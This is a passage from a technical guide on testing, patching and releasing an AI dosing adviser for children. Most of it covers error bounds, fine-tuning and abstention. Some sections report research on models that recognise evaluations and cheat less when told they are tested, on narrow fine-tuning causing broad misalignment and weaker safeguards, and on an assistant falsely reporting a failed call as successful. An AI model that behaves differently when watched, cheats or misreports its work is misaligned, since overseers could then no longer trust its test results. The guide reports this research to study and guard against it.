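The dosing adviser is easier to test than a flight computer, which takes in ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. To rule out an error rate of one per million doses, the hospital would need about 3 million test cases without an error. A hundred copies of the adviser, each taking ten seconds per case, could answer them in three and a half days.

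The harder part is knowing the right answers. A program can calculate them for cases built from templates, but two pharmacists can't work through 3 million real records. The hospital could therefore establish a very low upper bound on the error rate for template cases, which may not represent the ward, but only a looser bound for real ones.

Adding a second model doesn't avoid the problem. If two models each make one error in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one case in a million. But if a tenth of one model's errors are on cases that the other also gets wrong, both will be wrong on one case in 10,000. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to taking a vote among several separately written programs. Nobody can assume that the programs fail independently, and testing that assumption at very low failure rates takes as long as testing the combined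 system directly.

### The same score, different failures

Two systems can pass the same test after learning different rules. Suppose one reads the unit beside each weight and the other treats every weight as kilograms. On a ward that records only kilograms, both score 100%. However many cases from that ward are added to the test, the difference will not appear until the systems are given a weight in pounds.

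The training data and the usual test do not determine which of many equally accurate models the training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting values. The models in a group scored about the same on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, such as one using eye images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

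This is a strong argument for OOD testing, because only unfamiliar inputs can reveal which rule a system has learned. It also means that a hospital can't assume a new version with the same overall score as the old one will fail in the same places.

A system with a low average error rate can still be wrong for every patient in a small group. Suppose 1 in 200 records in a cell gives the child's weight twice, in different units, and the adviser gets all of these wrong. Its error rate in the cell is 0.5%, and it would pass 300 random cases without an error 22% of the time. The bound of 1% would be correct, yet every child with such a record would get the wrong dose. The hospital can test this group separately once someone thinks of it, but it can't test every possible group, and a bound on the average doesn't protect a group that nobody has identified.

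### Detecting unfamiliar cases

If the hospital can't test every kind of case, it might use a program that flags cases unlike those it has tested, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. This is difficult because the detector has to learn from familiar cases alone, or from a few unfamiliar examples, while the unfamiliar cases it will have to flag could be almost anything.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a detector can learn to tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. They found a necessary condition for learning and used it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings. One kind of obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases. A record that reads "weight 20" with no unit could come from a familiar ward that uses kilograms or an unfamiliar one that uses pounds, and a detector given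 only the text cannot accept one and flag the other.

Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turn several of the negative results into positive ones. The impossibility theorems are about uniform learnability, which requires one number of examples to be enough for every situation the detector might face. Garov and Chaudhuri also allow the number to vary with the situation.

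Their result makes detection more plausible, but a hospital may not know how many examples are enough because it doesn't know which situation it is in. It has to test a detector like any other component, and the test will cover only the unfamiliar cases that the testers supply.

### When a model recognises a test

All the statistical bounds assume that the system behaves in use as it did in the test. That assumption is less reliable for models that can distinguish testing from use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

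Testers can't rely on the model's text to reveal whether it has recognized a test. In earlier tests by the same institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal workings review transcripts from its behavioural audits. The investigator connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how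 much.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier tests.

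Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

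These experiments concern whether a model cheats or respects a restriction. They give no direct evidence that a model calculates doses more carefully when it recognises a test, though it might check its work more. The hospital can reduce the risk by making test cases look exactly like ward cases and not describing them as tests. It can also compare the adviser's error rate on invented cases with its rate on real records that pharmacists have already checked.

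### Methods that give more

A hospital can get a guarantee without any statistics if it can test every possible input. Suppose it replaces the free-text record with a form that has three fields: one of 60 drugs, a weight from 2.0 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1, and a choice of kilograms or pounds. There are 117,720 possible forms, and a program can check the answer to each. The adviser must also give the same answer every time, which the hospital can ensure by storing the answers in a lookup table. It then no longer needs the model for this task. There are far too many possible 40-page records to test them all.

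A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could list. A short conventional program might calculate the dose and refuse to display anything above the maximum dose. Engineers can prove that it does so for every weight and drug it accepts, even if a language model supplies the weight. The proof doesn't cover the model's reading of the patient's record. If the model reads 44 pounds as 44 kg, the program will correctly calculate the dose for the wrong weight, and the result may still be below the maximum.

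#### Adjusting for a different mix

When only the mix of cases changes, the hospital can reweight its test results by multiplying each cell's error rate by that cell's share of the ward's cases and adding up the products. The adviser got 8% wrong in one cell and nothing wrong in the others. That cell made up 5% of the test cases, so the overall error rate was 0.4%. On a ward where it makes up 30% of cases, the estimated error rate is 2.4%.

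The true error rates could be higher than these figures. Bounds that hold for all 20 cells at once allow an error rate of up to about 13% in the bad cell and 2% in each of the others, so the adviser's overall error rate on the second ward could be as high as about 5%.

The method assumes that cases inside a cell are equally difficult in the test and on the ward. It also can't help with kinds of cases the test left out, because they have no error rate to reweight.

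#### Giving a range instead of one answer

Conformal prediction adds a margin to each answer. The hospital runs the adviser on 300 cases with known doses and records each answer's error as a percentage. It takes the 298th smallest error, because 99% of 301, rounded up, is 298. If that error is 4%, the hospital reports each new dose with a margin based on 4%, and the resulting range will contain the correct dose at least 99% of the time.

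This method works for any model, however it reaches its answers, provided that the new cases come from the same source as the 300. Statisticians have extended it to known changes in the mix of cases, but it can't protect against unknown ones. The 99% is also an average over patients and over possible sets of test cases, so the range could be right for nearly all older children but wrong much more often for infants. If the adviser sometimes makes huge errors, the margin may become too wide to be useful.

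#### Forecasting rare failures

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each answer was right. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same questions by estimating how likely the model is to fail on each one. A question with a 1% chance of producing a bad answer will usually look safe if testers ask it once, but they can estimate the risk by asking it several hundred times or by reading the probabilities from the model itself.

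Jones and colleagues then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions rises. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. They then extend the line to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has a failure probability of about 0.1%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 1%. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third. Because the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, which gives 4.6% for the most dangerous question in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

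Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the riskiest ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

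Many small risks can add up, so the worst question isn't the only concern. If 10,000 questions each have a 0.01% chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk and found that it could be high even when no single question was very dangerous.

An error rate that the method puts at one in 100,000 could easily be one in 10,000, which is a wide margin for a hospital. Jones and colleagues also assume that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, and they studied misuse and harmful choices rather than mistakes in calculation. The method would be most useful for finding cases that the dosing adviser usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong, so that pharmacists can examine those first.

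## Fine-tuning on discovered failures

The hospital's tests showed that its dosing adviser gets 8% of unit conversions wrong in long free-text records. An obvious remedy is for pharmacists to write correct solutions to a few hundred such cases and for engineers to fine-tune the model on them. This is fairly cheap, doesn't change how nurses use the adviser, and usually fixes the original failures. But it may not help with similar cases that the new examples don't cover, and it can cause errors in cases the model used to get right.

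### What a patch changes

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make a desired output more probable. For each token of that output, the training program calculates a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token. If the model gave the "20" in "20 kg" a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3. Raising the probability to 90% reduces the loss to about 0.1.

This calculation doesn't include the reason 20 is right, so the loss falls just as far if the model links the number to a drug's name or the layout of the record. The model also uses the same parameters for all its other work, so a change made for long records can alter its answers about short ones. A case that the model got right before a change and gets wrong after it is called a regression.

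A low training loss is weak evidence that a patch has worked. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on reasoning traces from two sources. Models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 reached a much lower training loss than those trained on traces from gpt-oss-120b, but did worse on reasoning benchmarks.

### Patching the letter puzzles

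Very little new data can repair a letter-puzzle model. Zhao and colleagues took models that had failed on unseen operations and fine-tuned them on data that included a small share of the missing kind of question. A share of about 0.015% was generally enough for the models to recover quickly. In a data set with one question for each of the 456,976 four-letter strings, that would be about 70 examples.

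Seventy examples cover almost none of the possible strings, so the models must have learned to apply the new operations to strings outside the patch. The effect of the patch extended from a few dozen questions to a whole class of them, whereas Zhao and colleagues say that a patch only slightly widens the range of familiar inputs.

Fine-tuning helped less with unfamiliar strings. Zhao and colleagues counted the single-letter edits between the test strings and the nearest kind of string in training. Performance recovered quickly when the fine-tuning examples were close to the test strings, but at three edits it levelled off at its lower bound. They conclude that the models generalise only very locally. That seems harsh, since three edits is close to the maximum of four for two four-letter strings.

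The steps and the answers also improved at different times. A model could learn to give correct answers before correct steps, or the reverse, which is another reason to score them separately.

Larger models learned faster from the same share of new data, but like the smaller ones, they failed on questions that data didn't cover. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and raised the share of one-step questions. The models got better at one-step questions but worse at two-step ones. Engineers can reduce the risk of such losses by including plenty of familiar cases in the fine-tuning data.

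### When a rule changes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right. The prompt always stated the current rule.

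| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning on compass directions almost eliminated the starting model's ability to use left and right, cutting its score from 80.8% to 1.3%. RL improved all four scores, but by only three or four points on the card tasks, where the model still failed about 85% of the time. Chu and colleagues also found that RL worked only after some supervised training had taught the model a stable output format.

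*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this kind of failure to training prompts that never vary. The researchers used a similar card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After ordinary fine-tuning with moves called up, down, left and right, a Qwen model solved 98% of familiar puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the instruction to use the new names. When the researchers kept the numbers in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names, it succeeded 93% of the time.

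Varying the prompts largely solved this problem. When Lin and colleagues trained the model with random words as the names of the moves, it solved 84–92% of puzzles with new names. Adding worked steps to the examples raised this to 97–100%, compared with 55–76% for a version trained with RL.

The comparison somewhat favors supervised training, because the worked steps came from a model that had already been through RL on the same tasks. The RL baseline was also weak in places. A Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles. Even with both varied prompts and worked steps, the Qwen model solved only 40% of puzzles with a larger grid and two boxes, and 29% of card problems with five cards instead of four.

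If every example in a patch for the dosing adviser gives the weight in pounds, the model may learn to ignore the unit, as the fine-tuned clinic model did. The training examples should therefore include otherwise identical records in kilograms.

### When supervised training generalises

The biography experiment shows that success on a trained task can hide a weakness elsewhere. The supervised model had practised combining recalled facts with facts in the prompt, and it scored 90% on familiar chains of links but only 18% on chains with an unfamiliar kind of link. A model trained only on the two separate skills scored 35% on the familiar chains and 24% on the unfamiliar ones. Direct practice thus greatly improved performance on familiar chains but made it slightly worse on the least familiar ones, a result Cheng and colleagues call the "SFT Generalization Paradox".

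Broader training can do much better. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning traces, keeping only traces that reached the right answer. After eight passes through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, although this training covered neither subject.

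The improvement depended on the length of training, the training data and the size of the model. After one pass through the data, the model had gained little outside maths and had become worse at following instructions. Training it instead on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same maths problems lowered its programming score to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained almost nothing or got worse.

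These results rule out the claim that supervised fine-tuning can only make models memorise. They are less informative about a patch, which usually has far fewer examples and a much narrower purpose. Ren and colleagues also started from models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so their experiment provides little evidence about what a finished product might lose.

### Patched Go programs

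The board game Go provides an older example of repeated patching. Researchers found that they could beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, by capturing ring-shaped groups of its stones. Amateurs easily learn to defend against this attack. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to the program's training, and the patched program never lost to the original attacker.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained the attacker further against the patched program. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slightly different version of the same attack. The extra training used 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

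They also put their own copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. With a moderate amount of search, each new version usually beat all the earlier attackers, so the repairs lasted. But a newly trained attacker beat the final version in 81% of games, again by capturing a ring. More search made that version harder to beat.

The Go results are most relevant to systems that people deliberately try to fool, such as fraud detectors. A hospital's AI adviser would encounter new variants of a failure less often than KataGo did, because patients don't search for weaknesses in it. Still, the results show that a program can learn to handle thousands of examples of a problem without learning the general idea that a human gets from a few.

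### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50% of the time. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

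Models trained on secure code did not show emergent misalignment, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Fine-tuning on correct doses is more like training on secure code, so emergent misalignment is probably not its main danger. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which bad medical, financial or sports advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, but those data sets consisted entirely of bad advice, unlike one in which a pharmacist made a few mistakes.

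Later studies suggest that the effect is less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the 20% figure came from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because their responses differed in length from those in the bad examples.

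Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted it because their models were still getting better at the task after misalignment had begun to appear. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a version of each model every few steps and found that the last version without significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the task on average, and 75% in the worst case. Those versions may still have been slightly misaligned.

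Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, training on long reasoning traces for maths problems made models much more likely to answer dangerous requests. The models often wrote excuses such as "for educational purposes" before complying. Such reasoning appeared in 67% of responses after this training, 31% after training on the same solutions without the long traces, and 6% before fine-tuning.

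This is the more relevant warning for the dosing adviser, which should refuse to calculate chemotherapy doses because they are outside its operating range. If every fine-tuning example ends with a dose, the model may become less likely to refuse. The hospital should include some refusals in the training data and then test the model on other requests it should refuse.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) show how to run such tests well in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They asked the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and also measured refusals, coherence and general ability. For nearly every harmful data set, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. Fine-tuned models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ widely in what they did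 wrong, so a single safety score can miss an important change.

### The arithmetic of repeated patching

Zhao and colleagues believe that patching every failure is unsustainable. Whether they are right depends on how many failures each patch fixes. Suppose a task uses chains of five operations, each chosen from the same ten, with repeats allowed. There are 10^5, or 100,000, possible chains. If each patch fixed only one chain and took a day, fixing them all would take about 274 years.

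The number is much smaller if the failures have a common cause. Suppose the model fails only on particular pairs of neighbouring operations, and learning a pair in one chain fixes it in every other. Ten operations make 100 ordered pairs, and each chain of five contains four of them, so 25 well-chosen chains can cover them all. If the model fails only on individual operations, two chains can cover all ten.

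Training on some cases only sometimes carries over to new ones. The letter-puzzle models failed on the one pair they had not been trained on, while the model in the biography experiment handled most new chains of familiar links. The hospital therefore has to measure how far its own fix extends beyond the failures used in fine-tuning.

Some sets of failures are also small enough to cover completely. If the hospital's software only accepts weights in kilograms, grams, pounds or stones, engineers can train and test the adviser on all four. They still need to vary the surrounding records, because a closed list of units does not limit what else a nurse might write. When the whole input comes from a closed list, as with the three-field form described earlier, a lookup table is safer than fine-tuning.

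### How to repair and retest

The hospital should first find out why the adviser fails. Its tests already rule out the simplest explanations, since the adviser converts units correctly in short records and reads long ones correctly when no conversion is needed. Staff can ask it to quote the weight and unit from each failed record without calculating anything. If it quotes the wrong weight, practice at arithmetic won't help. If it quotes the right one and converts it correctly when asked separately, the problem is doing both together. Fine-tuning might then help, because Cheng and colleagues found that a model with both skills improved considerably after training on only 50 examples that combined them.

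Twenty-four failures are too few to train and test on, so the hospital needs to collect or generate more cases of the same kind. It should divide them into training and test sets before training begins, keeping cases from the same patient or template in the same set. Otherwise, the test set will contain near copies of the training examples.

| Group | Example for the dosing adviser | What it measures |
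|---|---|---|
| Training cases | Long free-text records in pounds and kilograms, for some of the drugs | Nothing, once the model has trained on them |
| New cases of the same kind | The same drugs and conditions, with different patients | Whether the patch fixed the known failure |
| Near relatives | The same conversion for a class of drugs left out of the training | Whether the repair spreads |
| Distant relatives | Heights in inches, for drugs whose dose depends on body size | Whether the model learned a more general skill |
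| Regression set | Cases from the other 19 test cells, and requests it should refuse | Whether the patch broke anything |

Cheng and colleagues' results show why the groups matter. A team that tested the supervised model only on new cases of the same kind would have reported 90% and missed the model's weakness on unfamiliar links.

The test groups should contain a normal mix of cases, including some that the old version got right. A model's answers vary from run to run, so if the hospital tested the patch only on past failures, some would come out right by luck even if the patch had done nothing. If the hospital tested it only on past successes, some would come out wrong by chance even if the patch had done no harm. Running the old and new versions side by side on new cases avoids both problems.

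Engineers should also save several versions during training. Schreiber and Goldstein's results support stopping early, but Ren and colleagues found that performance can dip before it recovers, so neither the first nor the last version is a safe default. The final test needs cases that played no part in choosing a version, because the chosen version may have passed the earlier cases by chance. If the hospital tried 14 versions that each had an error rate of 1%, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of them got through 299 cases without an error.

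### The patched dosing adviser

Suppose the hospital follows this procedure and runs both versions of the adviser on the same new cases.

| Test cases | Number of cases | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases of the same kind | 300 | 24 | 3 |
| The same conversion for a new drug class | 300 | 22 | 22 |
| The other 19 test cells | 5,700 | 0 | 6 |

The patch clearly fixed most of the failures it targeted. But three errors in 300 cases are compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.6%, so the hospital can't yet claim the rate is below 1%.

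The fix did not carry over to the new drug class. The model may have learned to link certain drugs with certain numbers instead of learning to check the unit. The hospital should still compare the answers case by case, because the two totals of 22 could represent the same 22 cases, or the fix could have corrected ten and broken ten others.

In the other 19 cells, the two versions differ on six cases, and the new version is wrong on all of them. If the patch had not changed the adviser's accuracy there, each difference would be equally likely to favour either version. The chance of all six favouring the same version would then be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3% (exact paired test, p = 0.03).

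Five regressions and no improvements would have given p = 0.06, which many researchers would call insignificant. That would be a poor reason to ignore five wrong doses, because the test helps to show only whether the new version is worse overall. Each regression is still a fault if the answer key is correct.

A summary score would not show any of this. Excluding the additional drug-class test, the adviser's errors fell from 24 to 9 in 6,000 cases, raising its accuracy from 99.6% to 99.85%. But suppose all six regressions are long free-text records in which the new version divides a weight already in kilograms by 2.2. Those children would get less than half the correct dose, in a cell where the old version had made no errors.

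The engineers can add more records in kilograms and more drug classes, then fine-tune again. They can also train on the six regressions and the failures from the new drug class, but they can't then reuse those cases as tests. The hospital needs new cases for the next round and has to rerun the whole map, because the earlier results, including every upper confidence bound, apply only to the old version. A patched model may also count as a changed product under a regulator's rules.

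### Alternatives to a patch

The quickest remedy is to narrow the operating range. The hospital could send long free-text records with weights in pounds to a pharmacist instead of the model. The model stays the same, so this causes no regressions. The extra work may be manageable if such records make up 5% of cases, but much harder to manage on a ward where they make up 30%. Software also has to recognise these records reliably, and a program that looks for "lb" would miss a note that says "forty-four pounds".

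A calculator is better than fine-tuning when the fault is in the arithmetic. The adviser would extract the weight and its unit, and a short program would convert the weight and calculate the dose. This would work for every drug whose dosing rule is in the program, including the class the patch didn't fix. A calculator can't correct a misread weight or unit, but a fixed rule could catch some of those errors, for example by stopping any calculation in which the child's weight has doubled since the last visit.

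Retrieval suits failures caused by missing or outdated knowledge. The system looks up the relevant guideline and adds it to the prompt, so staff can update a dose limit by changing a document instead of retraining the model. Cheng and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. On questions with an unfamiliar kind of link, a model that had the facts in its prompt answered 69.5% correctly, while a model that had to recall them from training answered 3.7% correctly. The two models were trained on different amounts and kinds of data, which may explain part of the gap. Retrieval can also fetch the wrong passage, and it would do little for an adviser that already has the fact it needs, such as the number of pounds in a kilogram.

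Reinforcement learning is worth considering when the adviser has the necessary skills but combines them badly, and when a program can check its answers. In one experiment, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C, and every four-number pattern built on it, from a model's Countdown training. The model still learned to use those patterns correctly. Before training, it had occasionally produced them, but very rarely for the right puzzles.

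RL is usually harder to run than supervised fine-tuning, and it isn't always better. When Ren and colleagues compared the two methods using the same model, questions and number of updates, supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. But the methods used different amounts of computing power, and RL is sensitive to the design of the reward, so the result doesn't show which is better in general. RL can also cause regressions, so a model repaired this way needs the same tests as any other patched model.

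For the dosing adviser, adding a calculator is the most promising fix if the adviser can copy the weight and unit correctly from the record. The hospital can exclude long records that give weight in pounds until the new system has passed its tests. If the adviser often copies the wrong weight, the hospital would do better to have nurses enter the weight and unit themselves.

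## Deciding on release and keeping use inside the tested range

Whichever repair the hospital chooses, someone has to decide which cases the dosing adviser may handle on the wards. The map gives an upper confidence bound on the error rate in each test cell. The highest error rate the hospital can accept in a cell depends on what a wrong answer would do to the child and on who checks the adviser's answers.

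### From bounds to decisions

The hospital should write down its limits before it sees the results, because a 2% bound is easier to accept once the adviser has achieved it. Amoei and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance for their audit of the errors that clinicians and models share, with a tighter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

If the hospital extends its tests until each of the 19 clean cells has 597 error-free cases, an upper bound of 1% on the error rate holds for all of them at once. The faulty cell, where the adviser converts units in long free-text records, has a bound of about 13%. If pharmacists check the recommendations, the hospital can multiply each bound by the share of errors they are likely to miss. The table uses 35% for that share, which is about how often physicians in the CORA trial switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

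| Test cell | Bound without checking | Bound with checking | Highest rate the hospital accepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a dose with the maximum, short tables | 1% | 0.35% | 2%, because a prescriber has already worked out the dose | Approve |
| Setting the rate of a drip, short tables | 1% | 0.35% | 0.5%, because an error can continue for hours | Approve with checking |
| Converting units, long free-text records | 13% | 4.6% | 0.5%, because confusing pounds with kilograms changes the dose by a factor of 2.2 | Exclude |

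More testing can change a decision. With about 1,200 error-free cases, the bound for the drip cell would fall to 0.5%, and the hospital could drop the check.

A small error rate can still affect many children. If the adviser makes 50,000 recommendations a year in the approved cells, tests that bound its error rate at 1% don't rule out 500 errors a year. Pharmacists who checked every recommendation and caught 65% of those errors would still miss 175.

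The figure of 500 errors a year is an upper limit rather than a forecast. If the wards' cases were spread evenly over the 19 cells, the 11,343 error-free tests together would lower the limit to about 13. The limit of 500 is safer for planning because it holds however the cases are spread across the approved cells.

The hospital also needs to know how often its staff get doses wrong without the adviser. If staff get 2% wrong, they make 1,000 errors in 50,000 doses, and rejecting the adviser over a possible 500 errors would probably leave children worse off. If staff get 0.2% wrong, they make only 100 errors, and the same bound of 500 is a good reason to keep testing.

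Checking also delays some correct doses. Participants in the pilot study, most of them nurses, rejected 16.5% of correct recommendations. At that rate, reviewers would reject more than 8,000 correct doses a year, and each would need a second calculation while the child waited.

### Keeping unsuitable cases out

An exclusion works only if the excluded cases don't reach the adviser. Fixed rules are the best way to stop them. Before the model runs, ordinary software can check that the drug is one of the 60 on the list, that the child's date of birth gives an age inside the range, and that the record has no more than 40 pages. These rules give the same result every time, and engineers can test them easily.

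Rules are less dependable when the fact they check is in free text. Suppose 2,500 long records with weights in pounds arrive each year and the filter misses one in ten. The adviser would answer 250 of them and, at an 8% error rate, get about 20 wrong, all in a category the hospital believes it has excluded. Recording the weight and its unit in separate fields would avoid this.

Staff can't write rules in advance to cover every unfamiliar case. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes using out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors to pick out inputs for closer scrutiny. A typical detector scores how unusual each input is, and engineers choose the score at which it flags an input. If they set it to flag 5% of ordinary cases, pharmacists would receive 2,500 false alarms in 50,000 ordinary cases.

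Such a detector may flag a harmless new heading and miss a changed unit, but it can still be useful alongside other checks. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which read an AI system's conversations and label them safe or unsafe. In one example, the guard's training data contained only successful function calls, but in the test a call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked. Guards often missed such unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, but a small guard combined with an OOD detector did better than a guard 20 times larger alone. The test cases were unfamiliar only relative to the guards' training data and involved faults such as deception, so they don't show that a detector would flag an unusual patient.

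### Letting the model decline

The adviser could also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Researchers call this abstention, and recent tests suggest that language models are poor at it.

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators reviewed 49 altered medical questions and judged that a clinician would have deferred or asked for more information on 38 of them. The model abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. Most of its abstentions were therefore right, but it answered 33 questions on which it should have abstained.

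Giving the model an "I don't know" option doesn't reliably help. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that only four of 17 models responded logically when this option was added, and some of the others chose wrong answers more often than before. The option's wording also affected how often models chose it, so the hospital has to test the exact wording it will use on the wards.

Models also still struggle to reject every option. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), three Qwen3.5 models lost 10–15 percentage points of accuracy on clinical questions when "none" replaced the correct option.

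Missing facts are a particular danger for a dosing adviser, because a model may invent a patient's weight and use it to recommend a dose. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in omitted facts without flagging it 41.1% of the time. It also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Those models are now old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model that reasons better will also abstain when it should.

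Researchers can make a model abstain more often, but it may then also abstain when it should answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. On three sets of questions where abstaining was appropriate, steering raised abstention from 0–44% to 88–98%. But it also raised abstention on friendly small talk from 8–14% to 64–90%. Asked "Hey man, what's up?", a steered Llama model replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. An adviser that abstained this often would hand over nearly every child.

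How often a model abstains doesn't show whether its abstentions are useful. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that physicians grading answers abstained more as the questions got harder, and that the language models used the option differently. It warns that a definite but wrong grade gives no signal that a physician should review the case, and that frequent abstention wouldn't prove that a model was abstaining on the answers it was likely to misgrade.

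The hospital can measure this by counting how many of the adviser's test errors fall among the cases that would have gone to pharmacists. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 cases, or 10%, go to them. If those cases were chosen at random, they would contain about 50 of the possible 500 errors, which would hardly justify the extra calculations. If they contained 400, the handover would be an excellent use of the pharmacists' time.

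Fixed rules should decide what happens when a weight is missing, with abstention as an extra safeguard. The pharmacist who takes over should receive the record without the adviser's draft answer, since an answer alone can sway people. The ward also needs a way to work when the adviser is unavailable. Chengshuai Zhao, a co-author of the letter-puzzle study, told VentureBeat that fallback strategies, expert audits and cross-checks between models are essential in fields such as health and finance.

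### What reviewers see and how well they check

In the experiments on lay readers and clinicians, no single format was best for every task. For the dosing adviser, the most useful display is probably one that a pharmacist can check in seconds. It would show the dose, the weight and unit, the line of the record they came from, and the maximum dose from the reference book.

In the cells where errors do the most harm, pharmacists should enter their own dose before they see the adviser's. A two-sided explanation may suit cases that call for judgment, such as adjusting a dose for poor kidney function. It had the lowest false acceptance rate among lay readers, though that could have been chance. A bare answer is enough if a separate program has already verified the calculation. If the supplier provides the full trace, the hospital should store it for investigators, but a busy pharmacist doesn't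 need to read it.

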